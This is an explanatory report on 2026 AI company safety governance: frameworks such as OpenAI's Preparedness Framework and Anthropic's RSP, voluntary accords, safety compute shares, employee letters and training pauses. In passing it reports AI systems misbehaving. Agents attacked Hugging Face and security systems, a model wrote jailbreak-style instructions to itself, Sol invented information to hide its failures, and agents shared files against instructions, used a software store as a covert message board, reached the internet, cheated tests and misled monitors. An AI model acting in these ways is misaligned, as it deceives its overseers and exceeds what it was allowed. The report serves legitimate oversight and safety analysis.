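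More evidence followed over the next three weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model.

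OpenAI had to protect against people misusing Astra and against Astra doing harm by itself. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI relied on further safeguards, such as software that screens conversations, to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse. It also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

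To test for misalignment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It added tempting targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. In a simulated version of that evaluation, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they concern a failure the company already knew about, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

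The monitoring changed more visibly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

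Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development of Astra, as its framework required. Slowing development is less than halting it, and OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new controls. On 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

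OpenAI has a defence in the framework's text. In August it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under the framework, a model that may be approaching that level needs extra safeguards during development, but development does not have to halt. When OpenAI made its formal finding on 1 September, it said in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient. Because OpenAI decides both when a model has reached the Critical level and when the safeguards are sufficient, it can avoid a halt by announcing the two together.

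OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, and OpenAI appears to have released Astra before publishing a new version. Outsiders therefore had no published Critical standard to check the company's judgement against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical 2025 post, said that even at the High level it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

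### A dispute over a table

Whether a company has kept its safety commitments can depend on how its framework is worded. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the company had broken its own safety commitments. OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for using a High cyber model widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also act independently for long periods.

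The framework mentions such autonomy in the column that explains the danger, but not as a condition in the column that lists the required safeguards. Another table requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked area. The Midas Project's reading of the text is therefore more natural. But the framework allows OpenAI to argue in such a report that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks by itself. If that was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have met the requirement by writing down the evidence, and the breach would be procedural.

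The Midas Project also accused OpenAI of violating California's Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The European Union has a code of practice that companies may use to show they comply with its AI Act. A company that signs the code must define levels of danger, including at least one that no model has reached, and estimate when its models might pass the highest level.

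These laws give companies more reason to follow their frameworks, but they may also encourage companies to write less demanding ones. If a regulator can punish a company for breaking a precise promise, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the promise must contain.

### How many companies wrote frameworks

Safety frameworks spread beyond the first few developers after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish rules for severe risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published them, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The 12 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

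The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. A short document with a very high threshold could satisfy the promise to publish, so the count measures only how many companies published a document.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, made a separate pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results.

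### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The most systematic check on voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept eight commitments to the Biden administration. Seven of the companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

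The commitments were too general to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. One is whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and another is whether it reports its models' limitations. The researchers searched company documents published up to the end of 2024, by hand and with an AI search tool. They gave a company 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence in its own documents and 0 if they did not, which produced 480 scores in all.

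The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60 per cent. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score here was 17 per cent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

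A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a company has good reason not to describe how it detects theft by staff. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues used no leaked documents, press reports or outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company controls what it publishes, but a company with good public relations could score well on something it does badly. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which a well-written blog post could largely satisfy.

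A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI was already having outsiders test its models before it signed, and would probably have continued anyway. Measuring the effect of signing would require knowing what each company did before July 2023, and preferably what similar companies did without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report within, say, six months of making a commitment, listing what they have done to fulfil it and saying what they changed.

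### Grades for the frameworks

Other organisations grade companies on their safety frameworks and on safety in general. In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not say clearly which capabilities would make the company stop development.

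For the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by Google DeepMind with a C. The other five were in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Both sets of grades were given before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before the incidents of summer 2026.

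The White House study and SaferAI measured different things, which is why OpenAI could lead the first with 83 per cent while no framework scored above 35 per cent in the second. Wang and colleagues looked for any evidence of an activity, while SaferAI compared companies' written rules with those of industries that have had decades to develop them. A company could score well with SaferAI by writing a strong framework and ignoring it, or score badly even if its engineers do more than its documents require.

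When both organisations published earlier grades in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that the grades left out some of its safety work. That may be true, but outsiders can only credit work they can see. Readers have more reason to be careful with the institute's letter grades, because the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and an overall grade depends on how the experts weigh very different things. Its judgement that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence is easier to accept, because leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have said much the same.

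### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company may rewrite its rules because they have become inconvenient or because it has learned more about the technology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most disputed example. From October 2024, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 ended that commitment when it took effect on 24 February 2026.

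| Situation | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model are not ready | Anthropic does not train or deploy it until they are | Anthropic would delay if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |
| A rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would admit the overall danger and urge the US government to act | Anthropic can argue that its model adds little to the danger, with approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
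| What Anthropic publishes | Reports on whether models have reached its thresholds and how it protects them | Regular reports on the risk from its models, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding |

The earlier pledge was less absolute than it sounded, because a footnote already made an exception in case a rival was reckless. Version 3.0 made competitors' behavior part of the rule itself. Anthropic would now pause alone only when it was ahead, when it would be least likely to lose its position by pausing.

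Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone if rivals were racing ahead. The company also found that tests often gave unclear results, since a model might do too well for Anthropic to rule out a danger but not well enough to prove one. Some of the security measures it had planned for more capable models, such as protection against the best-equipped government hackers, were probably beyond any private company without state help. Governments had also done less to regulate AI than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the original policy.

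Chris Painter, METR's policy director, thought the change understandable and liked the plan for public risk reports. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Another objection is that the old pledge was an informative signal because keeping it might one day have been very expensive, and Anthropic removed it as its models grew more capable and the chance of having to keep it increased. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for a company that was behind.

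The best defence of Anthropic is that it announced the change before breaking the old rule. If the company could not have met its own security requirements, leaving them in its policy would have misled people. This defence is stronger for the security measures than for the pledge to pause, because any company can stop training a model.

An August 2026 episode suggests how differently the two approaches can work. While OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A report that long gives outside experts much more to examine than a yes-or-no threshold. But it also makes it harder to say that Anthropic has crossed a line, because the conclusion depends on a long argument the company wrote.

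### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. The clause lets it lower its safeguards after a rival's reckless release, but it must first confirm "rigorously" that such a release has happened. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in the industry.

Such clauses are based on marginal risk, which is the danger one company adds to what already exists. This reasoning makes sense for a single company but can fail for an industry. Suppose, using invented figures, that after one reckless release the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 5 per cent. A second developer calculates that relaxing its safeguards would add half a percentage point and decides that this isn't meaningful. If it and seven others each add half a point for this reason, the chance rises to 9 per cent. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the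 rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but a company slightly better than the worst one may still be far below the standard it set for itself.

The requirement to announce any such change is probably the most useful condition, because the public and other companies would learn from it that standards were slipping. However, the framework also lets OpenAI take rivals into account without an announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. A rival's careless release could therefore influence what OpenAI considers adequate without OpenAI using the clause written for that situation.

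OpenAI did not cite the clause in its posts about Astra. Its more recent changes have mostly added requirements. In November 2026 OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. They improve on a checklist if someone independent looks for flaws in the argument.

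### OpenAI's reports of misaligned behaviour

A safety framework mostly covers what a company will do about a model's capabilities. Outsiders also need to know how models behave, and until 2026 they usually learned this from documents companies published with a new model. On 16 September, four days after Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI announced a process for publishing cases of misaligned behaviour more often, without waiting to collect several in one report. According to CNN, OpenAI said it wanted to share more because the industry had no common standard.

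The first reports covered six cases from the previous six months of training and testing. In one, an unreleased research model was writing summaries to help it remember a long task. It added instructions to itself, like those people use to get around a chatbot's rules, saying that it was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". In training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes included directions to invent information that would hide failures from the user. One agent uploaded files to the internet, without being told to, so that it could cite them. Other agents shared files publicly despite instructions to use only local ones, or used an internal software store as a message board.

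These are useful details, and publishing them is not obviously good for business. The message board also resembles the unauthorised communication between agents that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. If companies published such cases quickly, others could look for the same behaviour in their own models before it did harm.

OpenAI said the cases don't show that misalignment is frequent, but they don't show that it is rare either. Six cases in six months could come from a thousand training runs or from millions, and the total depends on how hard OpenAI looked and which cases it chose to publish. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be worse models or better monitoring. To show which, OpenAI would have to publish how much activity it monitored and what it counts as a case, and let an outsider check the cases it left out. Embedded evaluators, whom both OpenAI and Anthropic have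 promised to admit, could do that checking.

California's law requires developers to report some incidents, within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of what OpenAI described would fall well short of that. Its new process therefore covers the early warnings that the law leaves out, but OpenAI can stop publishing them at any time.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord was voluntary. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

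The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four things that each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems
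- an independent outside auditor who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor

Some companies already had parts of this. OpenAI, for example, had an internal advisory group and a board committee on safety. Outside auditors may be the biggest change, since they could check whether a company does what its own documents describe. Their usefulness depends largely on what they are allowed to see and what standard they apply. A company that chooses and pays its auditor also has some influence over how strict the auditor is, a problem that financial auditing has never fully solved.

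The Accord does not penalise companies that fail to comply. It suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

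The Accord repeats weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 promises. They recommended that commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. But the Accord applies the same page of commitments to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to OpenAI, which mainly sells access to models.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and made the promises a little more precise by setting dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By then they are also to announce how they will put the internal controls in place, including monitoring of their models' alignment. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim"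 to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of December. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because each company could set its own and the announced milestones do not include publishing the standards or the auditor's findings.

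## Computing power and staff for safety, and what employees report

AI companies have fewer chips than their researchers want, and their best engineers' time is scarce too. Chips used for safety research, such as studying how models deceive their supervisors, can't be used at the same time to train a better model or serve customers. How a company divides its chips and staff is therefore better evidence of its priorities than what its executives say. But a percentage for safety means little unless readers know what the company counted as safety work and what total it divided by.

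### One effort, several percentages

A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips (all numbers here are invented). In an ordinary week, it uses 50,000 for research and 40,000 to serve customers, and 10,000 are idle. Of the research chips, 2,000 run experiments on alignment alone, and 3,000 do work that makes models both safer and more useful. Of the customer chips, 2,000 run filters that look for misuse. The next week, a large training run ends and the company moves half the research chips to serving customers, while the safety teams continue their work as before.

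| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone (2,000) | All chips (100,000) | 2% |
| Alignment alone (2,000) | Research chips in the first week (50,000) | 4% |
| Alignment alone (2,000) | Research chips in the second week (25,000) | 8% |
| Alignment, dual-purpose work and filters (7,000) | All chips (100,000) | 7% |
| Alignment and dual-purpose work (5,000) | Research chips in the first week (50,000) | 10% |
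| Alignment and dual-purpose work (5,000) | Research chips in the second week (25,000) | 20% |

An honest company could report anything from 2 to 20 per cent, although its safety researchers were running the same experiments throughout.

Dual-purpose work is the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, counts as alignment research at OpenAI, but it also makes chatbots more pleasant to use, which sells subscriptions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition that outsiders could use to limit capability research. They decided against counting everything an AI company does as capability work, which would be hard to cheat but would prevent a company under a limit from using its remaining chips for safety. Their narrower definition still errs towards calling work capability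 research, because a company under a limit would be tempted to relabel its experiments. A company that publishes its safety share to impress the public has the same temptation.

Headcount is a useful measure of safety research that depends more on staff than on computing power. But an engineer may spend only one day a week on safety, and job titles are imprecise. Ian Hogarth's figure of 42 per cent of Anthropic's team working on alignment in 2021 describes a young research company with no product to sell. Comparing that figure with a share of computing power in 2026 can't show that Anthropic lost interest in alignment.

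### OpenAI's 20 per cent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains the best-known promise of computing power for safety. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to working out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the new team doing this work.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years. Many people took this to mean a fifth of all its computing power. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, the pledged amount would fall from 20 per cent of the total to 10 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that Sutskever and Leike never controlled towards the pledge.

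OpenAI appears not to have kept even the smaller promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarised, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. For 2 per cent to equal the promised amount, OpenAI's total computing power would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months that the team existed. OpenAI could have answered that it had until 2027 to supply the rest, but the team no longer existed.

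Leike supported these anonymous accounts under his own name. When he and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). By late August at least eight more safety researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Dissolving the team removed the one budget that outsiders could have compared with the promise, though spreading alignment researchers across a company need not reduce their work and may bring them closer to the models that matter. The episode concerns one promise and is more than two years old, so it doesn't show what OpenAI spends on safety now.

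### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic has since published a figure for computing power it had already used. On 17 September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things that laboratories could report: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power.

Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety included alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The share was 12 per cent for research directed by AI agents. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called the figures conservative because,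 when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

The percentages refer to research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported for Bloomberg that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring, which describes a larger base and a narrower activity than the figures cover. Spending figures give a rough sense of the difference. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and cites a report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models. If both figures cover the same year and the proportions still held in July 2026, 6 per cent of the research computing would be about 2.5 per cent of everything Anthropic spent. Safety researchers' salaries would be additional.

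Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that July week was typical, but it came before Amodei's call for a slower pace, so it offers a baseline. Anthropic intends to publish the measurements regularly, and later ones could show whether the call changed how the company uses its chips. The company expects its numbers to shift if the industry coordinates on pacing, but it is unclear how much the company would change them without that coordination.

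There is no agreed figure for judging whether six per cent is low for a company that warns of catastrophe. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. It would be more informative to know how often safety researchers ask for chips and get none, since refused requests were the main complaint at OpenAI.

Some critics are more concerned about the other 94 per cent. Nathan Calvin's list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the company's heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as very strict filtering of biological information. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may give up money to prevent misuse and still devote most of its research to making models more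 capable.

In August 2026 Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to safety-related work, about 2.7 per cent of the 5,567 employees listed on LinkedIn in late July. Because these experienced engineers had to leave other projects, the move probably delayed Anthropic's other work more than hiring 150 new people would have. Its value depends on how many people already did safety-related work and how long the engineers stay.

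### Where extra chips come from

A rise in the share of computing used for safety doesn't show whether a company has slowed capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a laboratory divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra chips for safety come from capability research, more capable models arrive later and researchers have longer to learn how to control them. If the chips come from customers, the models arrive on the same dates, but more safety research has been done by then.

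Gan's results support starting early. Giving customers' chips to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent if development at full speed is very dangerous, and from 25 to 14 per cent if it is less so. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The numbers depend on how much safety researchers learn from extra computing power, which is very uncertain. But if the model is roughly right, a company that says competition prevents it from slowing down could still reduce the danger a good deal by leaving its customers with less computing power. Anthropic's measure would rise whether the chips came from customers or from capability research, so outsiders would also need to know how much computing went to customers.

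### Comparing companies and checking their figures

Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar data, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A fair comparison with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would need shares calculated from the same kind of total, over the same period and with the same definition of safety. OpenAI and Meta have given general assurances that they are putting more into safety, but these don't include a share to compare with Anthropic's 6 per cent.

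Published research is easier to count but weaker evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their titles. Its author advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because DeepMind's entries came from an index of papers and the others' from company blogs. Titles also don't show how many chips or people the work needed.

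Companies could report their computing in a standard form, with outsiders checking it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for pacing needs this, because a company could otherwise break an agreement on chips that inspectors don't see. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in which a company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, and an outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

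Dean and Larsen think that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if the company tried hard to cheat. That would be precise enough to confirm the change in their example, a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of computing, but probably not to show whether the share for safety had risen from 6 to 8 per cent.

Auditors also need permission to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with extensive access studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic let them share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The company's reason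 is plausible, but readers can't check the conclusions. A detailed breakdown of how a company uses its computing power would raise the same problem, since it would show rivals what the company is working on.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees know details about budgets and tests that percentages don't show, and they can raise them with management or in public. In June 2024, a group including nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of putting profit and growth first, and asked AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistle-blowers. Several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

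A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and a later count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories warned that if AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

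The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from the evening of publication:

| Company | Signatories | Employees, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough, since LinkedIn profiles can be out of date and the totals include people who do no research. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign. Those who did included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, who had all left OpenAI in 2024, signed as employees of three different companies. According to thezvi, xAI was the only conspicuous absence.

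Amodei signed too, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Because many of the leaders already agreed with it, the letter is a poor test of whether employees can change their leaders' minds. It also contained no demands of the companies, whereas the 2024 group took a greater risk by demanding changes from their own employers. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories to the 2026 letter stayed anonymous, so some evidently thought signing it was risky.

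One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, did connect the letter with budgets, writing that recent events showed a need to dedicate more resources to alignment than people had thought. If the letter had demanded a minimum share of computing power for safety, it would have been a harder test of the companies' support, and it would probably have received fewer signatures.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break into other companies' systems or machines that replace humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate, so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. The 2023 extinction statement had attracted signatories in a similar way.

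The day after the letter was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter may have made this easier to say, but the attack on Hugging Face had just given him a reason to say it even without the letter.

### A resignation and anonymous warnings

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reported that his departure added to public anxiety about AI, and within days Amodei published his call for pacing. Coxon probably didn't persuade Amodei that pacing was needed, since Amodei had signed the employees' letter six weeks earlier, but he may have affected the timing. A disadvantage of resigning to change a company is that the people most likely to object to its next decision are no longer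 there.

On 24 November 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with internal discussions, reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were worried about the safety of unreleased models. The employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

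The sources had two main technical concerns. The first was that a capable model may learn during reinforcement learning to cheat on the tests or get around its safety restrictions. The second was that advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher, quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, said that if companies keep making models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". In some tests, people found it difficult or even impossible to control the models.

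Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios did not name these employees or include any response from executives to this allegation. Responding more generally, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training a recent model to strengthen security, which is better evidence than either company's statement about what it might do.

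Anonymity protects people who would risk their jobs or shares by speaking openly, but it also prevents readers from judging what each source had seen. A safety researcher who tested the models and a colleague who only heard about the tests would both count as familiar with internal discussions. LinkedIn listed about 16,000 employees at the two companies in July, so two dozen sources can't show how common these worries are. People who are alarmed may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

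The technical claims are easier to believe because there is other evidence for them. OpenAI's reports in September described a model that tried to hide its failures, and senior researchers at both companies have said publicly that alignment is unsolved. The claim about profits depends more on the anonymous sources. It is also partly a prediction about what executives will do, which even an employee with full access could get wrong.

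Democratic politicians soon took up the report. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted his party to make oversight of AI laboratories a priority, and said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. In public testimony, members of Congress could ask employees about particular models, tests and requests for computing power, but the employees would lose the anonymity that had allowed them to speak.

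## Decisions to pause training or withhold models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in 2026 because their models had done things nobody intended. How much an interruption reveals about a company's intentions depends on what the company stopped, what it kept doing and how soon it resumed.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI's posts in August and September. The companies usually write that "we" paused something, without naming the person or committee that decided. An exception is a security drive at Anthropic, which its security team directed. Several of the decisions concern reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks with a scoring system that rewards a model for doing well.

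| Date | Decision and trigger | What stopped | What continued | How it ended | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic froze its training environments because it was producing flawed ones faster than it could check them | Changes to the environments | Testing and repairs | After about a month, with stricter rules | No figure |
| April to early summer | Anthropic strengthened its security because its models had become a target and its use of AI agents had grown | Most new product features and some research | Work that did not conflict with the security drive | Most teams met the conditions for returning by early summer | The time of about 150 product engineers, and delayed features |
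| From late July | OpenAI responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run | Smaller runs, other research and product work | The largest run restarted on 28 August | "Great cost and delays", without a figure |
| Summer | Anthropic responded to its models' unauthorised access to real systems during tests | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | By 31 August evaluations and most training had resumed, but some environments remained paused | No figure |
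| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet new controls | Astra work that did | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | A delay of unknown length |
| By mid-September | Meta delayed a Muse model, citing safety and security | The release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 20 September | OpenAI responded to an agent that reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Releases of finished models | Training resumed on 1 October | 11 days of frontier training |
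| 28 September | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests | The release planned for October | Work on the underlying model | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November | An upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex |
| By November | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a recent model to strengthen security | Pretraining | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

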